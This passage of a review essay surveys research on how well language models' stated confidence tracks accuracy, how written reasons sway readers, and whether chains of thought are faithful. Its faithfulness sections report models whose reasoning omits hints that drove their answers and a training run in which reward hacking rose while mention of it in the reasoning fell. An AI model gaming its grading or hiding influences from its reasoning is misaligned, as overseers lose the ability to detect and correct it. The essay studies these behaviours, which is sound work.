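A more serious problem is that a model can make the same mistake every time. Ding analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate course had collected from three versions of GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. On difficult four-option science questions, the full version gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples for 77% of the entries, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini gave less consistent answers but was about as accurate.

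The students hadn't recorded the exact model versions they used, but Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with known versions and again found higher agreement without higher accuracy. A few questions may also have faulty answer keys. Some of the agreement seems to come from a preference for certain answer letters, since shuffling the options changed many majority answers.

Those GPT-4.1 answers came without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning first seems to help: when GPT-4.1 mini did so, 28% of its highly consistent answers were wrong, down from 39% without reasoning. Althoubi's experiment suggests that reasoning has two opposite effects. It reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of the eight runs were right, from 37% to 14% on average. But when two runs were both wrong, reasoning made them more likely to give the same wrong answer. For Qwen3 8B on mathematics problems,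 the chance of a match rose from 0.38 to 0.51. It rose in all ten comparisons, and the pattern held when Althoubi looked only at problems that the model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning.

Overall, agreement separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well with reasoning on. For the 8B model on the mathematics problems, AUROC was 0.918 with reasoning on and 0.952 with it off. But Althoubi's result held on only three of the five sets of questions, and Welch and colleagues found the opposite in most of their tests. It therefore isn't clear whether reasoning makes agreement a better or worse guide to which answers are right.

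Althoubi tested seven methods that give more weight to runs with higher confidence, using eight models and five sets of questions. None of the 280 combinations was significantly more accurate than a plain majority vote. In the example with ten runs, weighting could hardly help, because all ten have the same token probability.

Drawing more samples can't fix a mistake that appears in every one of them. Similarly, Koriat's model predicts that people will feel sure of mistakes they widely share. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeated in all 15 of its samples. On science questions, large models made far fewer of the less consistent errors than small models did, but no fewer of the repeated ones. A method that detects errors by how much the samples vary had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54 on the repeated errors, no better than chance.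 This is almost inevitable, because no right answer can have higher agreement than an error that appears in every sample.

A second model may catch some of these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error every time. But different models' errors are not fully independent. Ding found 15 science questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 got wrong. The two models chose the same wrong option on ten of them, about twice as often as their general preferences for certain answer letters would predict.

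## Do models that reason at length state their confidence more accurately?

Reasoning can make a model's answer-token probability nearly useless as a measure of confidence, because the answer becomes predictable from the reasoning before it. Stated confidence could avoid this problem, since the model generates it after reasoning, and doubts or rejected alternatives expressed there can lower it. Findings differ on whether long reasoning makes stated confidence more accurate, partly because the studies compare different things.

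### Reasoning models against ordinary ones

The most favourable evidence comes from *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025). The study paired six reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families, all with about 32 billion parameters, and gave each model 1,000 questions from each of six sets. Two sets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, test factual knowledge. The other four sets contain harder multiple-choice questions, and two of those sets are mathematical.

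Every model had the same instructions to reason step by step to an answer, assess that reasoning, and then choose one of ten confidence levels, from "Almost no chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). The ordinary models therefore wrote reasons too, but their chains of thought were shorter and more direct. So the experiment mainly compares long reasoning with brief reasoning, rather than with no reasoning.

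The table shows how three of the pairs did on the factual questions. The ordinary model's figure comes before each arrow and the reasoning model's comes after it.

| Questions | Models | Share right | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.718 → 0.727 | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 |
| TriviaQA | GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 0.814 → 0.824 | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.675 → 0.777 |
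| TriviaQA | EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | 0.715 → 0.687 | 0.130 → 0.104 | 0.749 → 0.763 |
| NonambigQA | Qwen2.5-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.517 → 0.491 | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.720 → 0.749 |
| NonambigQA | GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 0.640 → 0.570 | 0.246 → 0.209 | 0.643 → 0.721 |
| NonambigQA | EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | 0.511 → 0.452 | 0.302 → 0.288 | 0.721 → 0.743 |

On NonambigQA, all three reasoning models were less accurate than their non-reasoning counterparts but better calibrated, so higher accuracy can't explain their better calibration. The non-reasoning models nearly always reported high confidence. Qwen2.5-Instruct gave one of the top two confidence levels for more than 80% of its TriviaQA answers, while its reasoning counterpart, R1-Distill-Qwen, used a wider range, though it seldom went below 0.5.

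On some of the hardest questions, long reasoning made a model less overconfident but not much better at recognising its mistakes. On the non-mathematical part of SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level exam questions, R1-Distill-Qwen had an ECE of 0.245, compared with 0.431 for its non-reasoning counterpart, but their AUROCs were close, at 0.537 and 0.522.

Yoon and colleagues report that the reasoning model did better on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. Their count omits one small failure on mathematics questions from the MMLU-Pro test, where R1-Distill-Qwen had a higher ECE than its partner (0.105 against 0.094). The published tables also give two reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, identical results to three decimal places on all six question sets, so at least one model's figures were probably copied by mistake. Without those two models, the reasoning model did better on every measure in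 20 of 24 comparisons, which is still a strong result.

The possible error is unfortunate because Qwen3 offers the cleanest test. The researchers could switch its reasoning on and off. In a separate test, where models gave their confidence only as a phrase such as "Highly likely", switching reasoning on lowered Qwen3's ECE on TriviaQA from 0.169 to 0.079 and raised its AUROC from 0.673 to 0.778.

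The gain in calibration is less secure than the gain in discrimination. When the researchers asked for a plain number instead of one of the ten levels, R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE on TriviaQA was 0.184, close to its partner's 0.195 and far above the 0.042 in the table. On NonambigQA, three of the four reasoning models in this test had a higher ECE than their partners. But all four had a higher AUROC on both datasets, by 0.05 to 0.15. Long reasoning seems to have helped these models distinguish questions they could answer correctly from those they couldn't, and the ten levels helped them state their confidence accurately.

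### What the reasoning has to contain

One question in the experiment was which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500. The researchers interrupted R1-Distill-Qwen at many points in its reasoning and asked for an answer and a confidence level. It always answered "Cleisthenes", which is right, but its confidence rose after it recalled that Cleisthenes had created the council, fell when it brought up Pericles, and rose again once it had rejected him.

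Yoon and colleagues tested whether such changes are improvements by interrupting several models after each tenth of their reasoning. On NonambigQA, the reasoning models' Brier scores improved steadily as they reasoned. The ordinary models' scores were best before they had written any reasons and worse at the end. This is the study's most direct evidence that brief reasoning can make stated confidence less trustworthy.

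The researchers then deleted parts of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning and asked it again for an answer and a confidence level. In one version, they cut the passage in which the model assessed its confidence. In a second, they had GPT-4.1 remove hedges such as "I think" and "maybe". In a third, they had GPT-4.1 remove explored alternatives and backtracking, leaving only support for the final answer.

| Reasoning the model could see | TriviaQA: ECE | TriviaQA: AUROC | NonambigQA: ECE | NonambigQA: AUROC |
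|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| No assessment of confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| No hedges | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| No alternatives or backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Without the alternatives, the model was about as badly calibrated as it was with no reasoning. The remaining text was essentially a list of supporting reasons, which didn't improve people's calibration in the 1980 experiment either. The supporting reasons still carried some information, since AUROC was higher with them than with no reasoning. Deleting the assessment of confidence made little difference, so thinking about the question seems to matter more than thinking about how sure to be.

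Removing hedges made the model more overconfident, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better. On TriviaQA it gave almost every answer a confidence of either 95% or 65%, and the answers at 95% were generally right. The hedges had apparently lowered its confidence without distinguishing its mistakes very well. If a model bases its confidence partly on the tone of its own text, a confident tone could also make it overconfident.

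This experiment doesn't separate the effect of considering alternatives from the effect of expressing doubt. For example, deleting a passage about Pericles that ends "I don't think he was the one" removes both. The edits also produced text that R1-Distill-Qwen might never have written, and the researchers tried them on only one model.

A further test suggests that the style of reasoning matters, whatever the model's training. Yoon and colleagues showed three ordinary models three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning before each question. GLM-4's ECE on NonambigQA fell from 0.338 to 0.126, and its AUROC rose from 0.573 to 0.715. The other two models improved less, with ECE falling from 0.309 to 0.269 and from 0.326 to 0.279. But making reasoning models think for longer, by adding the word "Wait" when they were about to stop, didn't reliably make their confidence more accurate.

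### Missing solutions and uncertain lifespans

Exploration should matter most when a question has many answers. In *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models to find every solution to a problem, such as every set of numbers from a list of ten that adds up to 62, or every timetable without clashes between courses, rooms and teachers. The researchers compared three pairs: Qwen3-8B with its reasoning off and on, DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-4o-mini with o4-mini. After listing its solutions, each model rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

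On the timetables, models with short reasoning typically found few solutions but gave their lists very high confidence. Their ECE, which here measures the gap between confidence and the share of all solutions found, was above 0.78 in every family. With long reasoning, ECE fell below 0.10 for o4-mini but stayed above 0.56 for the two open families. In one test with long reasoning, Qwen3-8B found only 10% of the timetables, and its ECE of 0.77 implies that its confidence was still about 87%.

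Guan and colleagues also stopped the reasoning at intervals and found that models discovered more solutions and became less confident as they went on. Confidence should fall when a model finds solutions it had missed. However, the researchers asked how confident each model was in its "proposed answer". A model that had listed three correct timetables out of thirty might have thought the question was only about those three, in which case high confidence would be reasonable. The size of the overconfidence is therefore less certain than the improvement.

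Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, gave 11 models six sets of questions. On average, the models were 88% confident and right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard sets and were underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists also find this pattern, called the hard–easy effect, in people. It arises when confidence varies less than accuracy across question sets.

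The researchers made one of the question sets themselves so they could vary the difficulty without changing the type of question. Each question gave a person's sex and an age they had already reached. The model had to predict how long the person would live and give the probability that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the correct answer. Official life tables supply the true probability. On average, the models gave a 34.2% probability of being within one year, when the true figure was 9.6%, and an 80.5% probability of being within 20 years, when the true figure was 92.0%.

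The five models that Michael and colleagues classed as reasoning models stated their confidence much more accurately on this set than the six they classed as chat models, although the two groups' guesses were almost equally good. Average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.037 for the reasoning models and 0.150 for the chat models. The correlation between stated and true probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models.

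It is hard to credit this difference to reasoning, partly because some models seem to have memorized the life tables. About 71% of the answers from both DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly used specific values from them. Memorization can't explain everything, though, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 almost never showed such signs and still had an ECE of 0.040.

Second, the labels may not match how the models ran. On logic puzzles from a law-school admission test, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a "chat" model, got 96.5% right, like the best reasoning models. The two Claude "reasoning" models got 41.9% and 45.3%, closer to the ordinary models. This suggests that Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned at length and the Claude models didn't. If so, Claude Sonnet 3.7's good result on lifespans is evidence that long reasoning wasn't necessary.

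### More reasoning from the same model

Comparing different models can confuse the effects of reasoning with those of training. Several studies avoid this by varying how much a single model reasons, and they provide most of the evidence that more reasoning makes stated confidence less accurate.

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort on five sets of questions. On average, both accuracy and calibration improved with more effort, although they write in the abstract that models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points and cut expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5. Calibration worsened on SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, where accuracy rose only a little and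 ECE rose much more.

The researchers also looked at questions that the models got wrong at every level of effort. Because accuracy on these questions was zero, ECE equals average confidence, which rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude.

That result is worrying, but the comparison included only wrong answers, so any rise in confidence would look harmful. If o3-mini also became 15 points more confident in answers that were always right, it would separate right answers from wrong ones better than before, and someone who knew its record could correct for the general rise. But if its confidence in right answers rose by less than 7 points, more reasoning would have made its mistakes harder to spot.

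Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, report a larger effect, but on a different measure. They gave models 300 statements from United Nations climate reports, in which scientists label their findings as having low, medium, high or very high confidence, and asked them to guess the hidden label. A second task used an international agency's ratings of the strength of the evidence that various substances and exposures cause cancer.

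Gemini 2.5 Flash guessed 41.7% of the climate labels correctly without reasoning and 45.0% with a small reasoning budget. Accuracy fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. Its guesses also became too high on average. By the researchers' measure, overconfidence on the climate labels rose from 6% without reasoning to 21.3% with 384 tokens. On the cancer ratings, it rose from 15.6% to 35.6% with 320 tokens.

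"Overconfidence" here means overestimating how sure the scientists were. The experiment did not measure how sure a model was of its own guesses, so a model that guessed "very high" might have been only 40% sure of that guess. The results are good evidence that more reasoning can make a model's judgements of scientific evidence worse, but only indirect evidence about its confidence in its own answers.

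Access to a search engine raised the same model's accuracy to 88.3%, and Lacombe and colleagues conclude that missing information is a bigger obstacle than too little reasoning. That may be true, but the improvement is weak evidence for it, because the statements come from public reports in which each sentence is followed by its label, and the model may have found the labels there.

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) is the most recent of these studies and the weakest. It gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small ordinary model, 47 questions with tempting wrong answers, using prompts that asked for no, light, medium or heavy reasoning. Across the whole study, which also included a larger model, only 42% of replies were usable. The paper reports that calibration was worst with light reasoning, but its figures can't be right because they include an ECE smaller than the difference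 between average confidence and accuracy. This is impossible because opposite errors don't cancel out in ECE.

The paper reports an ECE of 0.044 and a difference of 0.493 between average confidence and accuracy for the no-reasoning condition, which is impossible if both describe the same answers. The simpler figures are evidence against the paper's conclusion. Accuracy rose from 46.1% with no reasoning to 73.9% with heavy reasoning, and overconfidence fell from 49.3 to 24.5 points.

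### Why do the results conflict?

Much of the conflict comes from treating two comparisons as one. The next table shows how accuracy and average confidence changed in five cases. The confidence figures marked "about" are estimates based on the assumption that ECE consists entirely of overconfidence.

| Study and questions | What changed | Accuracy (points) | Average confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
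| Yoon and colleagues, NonambigQA | Qwen2.5-Instruct to R1-Distill-Qwen | −2.6 | about −13 |
| Same study, NonambigQA | GLM-4 to GLM-Z1 | −7.0 | about −11 |
| Mei and colleagues, GPQA | Low to high effort | +10.8 | about +5 |
| Same study, questions always answered wrongly | Low to high effort, o3-mini | 0 | +7 |
| Hiremath and Hiremath, trap questions | No reasoning to heavy reasoning | +27.8 | +3 |

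Replacing an ordinary model with one that explores alternatives lowered confidence, but asking a model to reason more raised it. The extra reasoning improved calibration only where accuracy rose by more than confidence. These results are compatible, because the first few alternatives may reveal that an answer is doubtful, while later reasoning may mostly return to an answer the model has already chosen. The failure of Yoon and colleagues' added "Wait" fits this explanation, but nobody has tested it by measuring the same models' confidence, on the same questions and scale, as their reasoning increases from none to very long.

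Missing knowledge probably explains some of the harm. Reasoning for longer can help a model solve a science problem, but it can't supply an obscure date that the model never learned. In an example from *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), gpt-oss-20b considered a few possibilities and declined to answer when it reasoned briefly, but when it reasoned for longer it went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", which was wrong. Wrong answers also appeared earlier in the longer reasoning and recurred more often.

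But missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because Yoon and colleagues found the clearest gains in calibration on factual questions, where reasoning hardly improved accuracy. Which effect is stronger may depend on the content of the reasoning. Repeating "2005" adds no evidence, but asking whether it might have been 2003 could reveal how little the model remembers. The deletion experiment supports this, although it removed doubts as well as alternatives.

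Studies that only observe how long a model reasons are weak evidence here. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, notes that wrong answers often come with longer reasoning than right ones, but hard questions could cause both the length and the mistakes. Guan and colleagues' finding that longer reasoning went with lower confidence has the same problem, though their test of stopping the reasoning at intervals avoids it.

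Model size may matter too. Yoon and colleagues found that the advantage of reasoning models grew with size. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) summarises work by Wen and colleagues in which small models were overconfident on everything, while larger ones were underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones. But size can't explain the conflicting results by itself, because Mei and colleagues found both benefit and harm in the same two models, depending on the questions.

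The choice of measure also makes the results harder to interpret. A model that always says 90% will have a lower ECE whenever reasoning makes its answers more accurate, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Mei and colleagues found a correlation of −1 between accuracy and ECE for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking across their five sets, which is what a model with almost constant confidence would produce. AUROC would detect this problem but not a general rise in overconfidence. The best evidence for long reasoning is that it improved both measures in most of Yoon and colleagues' comparisons.

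### Confidence, commitment and guessing

Stated confidence could also be a better guide to what a model will do than to whether it is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions and state their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose between giving it to a user and saying "I don't know". Kumaran compared how well the same confidence figures predicted this choice and how well they predicted correctness:

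$$\Delta=\text{AUROC}_{\text{choice}}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

Four models without long reasoning stated their confidence as one of ten levels. These ratings predicted whether an answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.65. In all eight combinations of model and question set, they predicted the choice better than they predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.05 to 0.26 higher.

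This could happen even if stated confidence were a genuine but noisy estimate of correctness. If a model declined to answer whenever its confidence was below 70%, its confidence would perfectly predict that choice, however poorly it predicted correctness. To address this objection, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that answer-token probability could explain. The remainder still predicted the model's choice but barely predicted correctness. Token probability is an imperfect measure of all the information the model has about its answer, so this result weakens the objection but doesn't eliminate it.

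Stated confidence also predicted the choice better than it predicted correctness in four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and gpt-oss-120B, so long reasoning doesn't remove the problem. The result resembles Koriat's finding that people's confidence predicts whether they will repeat an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is correct.

Current figures on guessing also measure whether a model answers or declines. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, reports a "hallucination rate" for its AA-Omniscience test. The rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined.

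Such a rate doesn't show how well calibrated a model is, because it changes with how confident the model must be before it answers. Imagine a perfectly calibrated model that is 90% sure of 40 answers and 30% sure of 60 others. If it answers everything, it gets 46 questions wrong and declines none, so its guessing rate is 100%. If it answers only when it is 90% sure, it gets 4 wrong and declines 60, so its rate is 4/64, or about 6%.

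The rate also doesn't account for how many questions a model answers correctly. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, gives wrong answers to 6 of the other 10, and declines the rest. Its rate is 60%, yet 94% of the answers it gives are right. A model that answers 40 correctly, gives wrong answers to 6 of the other 60, and declines the rest has a rate of only 10%, but 87% of its answers are right. A user who sees only the answers therefore has more reason to trust the first model.

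Comparing the rates of different companies' models wouldn't isolate the effect of reasoning either, since the models differ in training as well as reasoning effort. The gpt-oss-20b results suggest that more effort can turn a refusal into a wrong answer. To find out whether this happens in the newest models, and whether they state lower confidence in those wrong answers, researchers would have to run each model at several levels of effort and ask for a probability even on questions it would otherwise decline to answer.

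## Can a reader judge an answer's reliability from the reasons written with it?

Suppose a model answers "Rome" to the question about the Sabines with a well-calibrated confidence of 60%. If it also writes a fluent paragraph about Roman history, a reader may become 90% sure of the answer. A model can therefore estimate its own reliability well and still leave readers overconfident, so researchers have to measure the model's calibration and its readers' calibration separately.

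### What readers conclude from an explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured the model's confidence and readers' confidence in the same answers. For multiple-choice questions, they took the model's confidence from its answer-token probability. For short-answer questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". The model then explained the answer it had already chosen. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 answers with explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The table gives the AUROC for both kinds of confidence.

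| Model and questions | Model's confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o-mini, short answers | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their ECE was also much higher than the models', and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because they trusted the answers too much. The researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. The same readers would look less overconfident on easier questions, but that wouldn't make them better at spotting mistakes. These models are old, but the figures for their own confidence are still current. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results on factual questions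 and finds AUROCs mostly between 0.70 and 0.85.

In the second experiment, another 179 people read explanations of three lengths that opened by saying the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure of its answer. The opening phrase strongly affected readers' confidence. Longer explanations also made people more confident, but no better at recognising right answers. Average AUROC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 when people saw only the answer and the phrase. Both figures are low partly because the researchers assigned the phrases without regard to the model's confidence, so readers who took them seriously were often misled.

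Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the judgements in which the phrase happened to match the model's confidence, such as "not sure" when its confidence was low. In this subset, readers were better calibrated than in the first experiment and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This only simulated a model that matches its phrases to its confidence, and people who regularly used such a model might respond differently. The improvement probably came from the phrases rather than the explanations, since longer explanations had not helped. Matching phrases didn't help readers answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, probably because few of them knew enough to replace a doubtful answer with a right one.

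### Why an explanation makes a claim more believable

People become surer of a claim when they explain it themselves or read someone else's explanation. Tešić and Hahn (2023), in *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim*, suggest that readers partly treat an explanation as evidence about the person who gives it. In one experiment, 52 people read five dialogues in which a speaker made a claim, for example that the Black Death ended mostly through quarantines. For one group, the speaker added that people had avoided the infected, stayed at home or fled to the countryside. This describes the quarantines but gives no evidence that they ended the plague.

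Average confidence in the claims was 61.7% with an explanation and 51.0% without. The speaker's rated reliability was 58.4% with an explanation and 45.0% without. In a statistical analysis, the change in rated reliability accounted for about 90% of the effect on belief. That analysis can't establish whether the change in rated reliability came before the change in belief, because someone who finds a claim convincing may then think better of the speaker. But in a later experiment the researchers varied the speaker's reliability directly, and belief in the claim changed too.

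It is often reasonable to trust a person's answer more when they give reasons for it, since someone who can explain a subject usually knows something about it. This is less reasonable with a language model, which can explain a wrong answer almost as fluently as a right one. For example, the system that wrongly answered "sugar cube" to the riddle could explain how that answer fit every line.

### Showing readers the model's reasoning

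A chain of thought might be more informative than a defence of a finished answer, because it can include doubts and abandoned attempts. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared the two in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. Their participants were high-school graduates, in five groups of 25. Each person got eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek-R1. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

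| What readers saw besides the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who read the chain of thought accepted far more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that chains of thought persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right. The conclusion fits the one-sided arguments a little better, since these also raised acceptance of wrong answers by 4 points.

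Adding arguments for and against was the only change that improved both figures by more than a few points. The method resembles the 1980 table of reasons, except that a model wrote the reasons and someone else judged the answer. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a 7-point drop in the share accepted could easily be due to chance.

Readers' sense of having understood was a poor guide to whether an answer was correct. They accepted 87% of answers when they called the chain of thought helpful and 36% when they called it unhelpful, but their judgments were correct less often when they called it helpful (56% versus 67%).

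Readers also overlook many faults in a model's reasoning. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people one chain of reasoning about whether a scene was morally acceptable, and asked whether it contained a factual or logical error. People reported an error in 69% of the chains with a planted contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 16% of the chains that had none. Missing steps, the fault people noticed least often, were the most common fault in reasoning that the researchers had not edited.

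People also reported errors more often in chains with hedged wording (50%) than in those with confident wording (41%), but they trusted the model about equally in both cases. This seems to conflict with the strong effect of "I am not sure" in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments. The tasks were very different, but one possible reason is that a direct statement about the answer is easier to use than a "perhaps" in the middle of an argument.

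### Does the reasoning report what produced the answer?

Even a reader who follows every step may learn little about how the model reached its answer. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reports what actually produced the answer, and they usually test this by planting a hint. In the version that *CRoS* (2026) describes, researchers take questions that a model answers correctly, add a hint that points to a wrong answer, and keep the cases in which the model switches to that answer. The hint very probably caused the switch, so faithful reasoning should mention its influence:

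$$\text{acknowledgement rate}=\frac{\text{switches where the reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

The best-known results come from Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to the summary in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left the hint out tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a long explanation is not a sign that the model has disclosed the hint. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, their reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

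Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1, with 498 multiple-choice questions. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. The low figures from 2025 are therefore not typical of all reasoning models, but the rate also depends on how acknowledgements are identified. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

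A keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this to mean that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. A simpler explanation may be that short answers leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, people who read only the answer miss the acknowledgement. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users summaries instead of the full chain of thought.

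*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) criticizes hint tests, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that a model may mention a hint in a final check without having relied on it. Hints also give the model a shortcut that most questions don't offer. gpt-oss-20b needed its reasoning to solve competition mathematics problems, and changing numbers in that reasoning often changed its answers. So when models rarely acknowledge hints, this shows that reasoning can leave out an important influence, but not that the written steps are usually irrelevant.

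### Google's accidental penalty

Training can make reasoning less informative even when nobody intends it to. In a small training run, Google penalized a model for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task), and the penalty also affected the model's written reasoning. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

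If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, while mentioned hacks would have fallen only from 89 to 80. So the model still mentioned most of its hacks in its reasoning, but someone who judged it by how often it wrote about hacking would have thought it was improving.

The penalty is a likely cause, because in a comparison run where the reasoning did not affect the grade, the model wrote about hacking roughly as often at the end of training as at the start. The run concerned hacking rather than confidence, but a penalty on written doubt might similarly remove the doubt from the text while leaving the answers just as uncertain.

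### An accurate number beside unrelated reasons

A model's stated confidence can be fairly accurate without any written reasons. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) told Gemma 3 27B to state its confidence in factual answers without reasoning first. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71. They traced this confidence to a signal that forms in the model's internal activity just after the answer, before the model reaches the point where it has to give a rating. When they replaced this activity with activity from a question the model was unsure about, its stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same.

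An explanation written by such a model might not mention whatever produced the signal. The number could match the model's accuracy even if the reasons beside it had played no part in producing it. But reasons can affect the number. When R1-Distill-Qwen reasoned before stating its confidence, removing doubts or rejected alternatives from its text changed the result.

Good reasons can also accompany an unreliable confidence figure. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. A good explanation would make such a number more believable but no more accurate, so finding the reasons convincing is no substitute for checking the number against how often the model has been right.

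### When readers can check the steps

The best argument for written reasons is that a reader can check some of them without trusting the model. When a model multiplies 17 by 24 in written steps, for example, a reader can confirm each one. A valid calculation supports its result even if the model found the answer another way. Faithfulness therefore matters much less when the steps prove the answer than when the reader wants to know what influenced the model.

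Experiments offer some support for the idea that readers can judge an answer's reliability from its reasons. Park and colleagues found that people who noticed a planted error rated their trust at 1.99 out of 7, compared with 3.12 for those who missed it. This may be partly because sceptical people look harder for errors, but it suggests that readers take the faults they find into account. In *ReTrace* (2025), a small study with easily checked answers, people who read the raw chain of thought judged 17 of 18 answers correctly. No group saw the answers alone, though, so the reasoning may not be why they did well.

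Readers who can check an answer themselves can also do without the reasons. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, among people who said they already knew how to solve a problem, those shown only the answer judged it correctly 80% of the time, compared with 64% for those also shown the chain of thought. Among people who said they couldn't solve it, the chain of thought raised correct judgements from 47% to 59%. These subgroups are small, but the results suggest that reasons help most when a reader can follow a solution but couldn't produce one.

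People don't always act on the evidence available to them. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a tool that matched each claim in a model's answers about research papers with its evidence. The 26 participants trusted the model less when they used the tool, but didn't rely on the model's answers significantly less. Some had little time to make corrections.

The question about the Sabines is harder to check than a multiplication. If a model writes that it associates them with a painting of Roman soldiers, the reader can't confirm this from the text and needs another source or some knowledge of the model's record. People may not look for either. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people who were unsure of their own answer followed a consistently unhelpful model 61% of the time. This rate fell to 21% only among people who had been very confident beforehand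 and had also received feedback that the model was wrong.

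## Which ways of asking a model produce honest uncertainty?

Readers who can't use a model's reasons to check its answer may have to rely on its stated confidence, which depends on how the user asks for it. The user can ask for a percentage alone, or first have the model reason, rate rival answers or look for mistakes.

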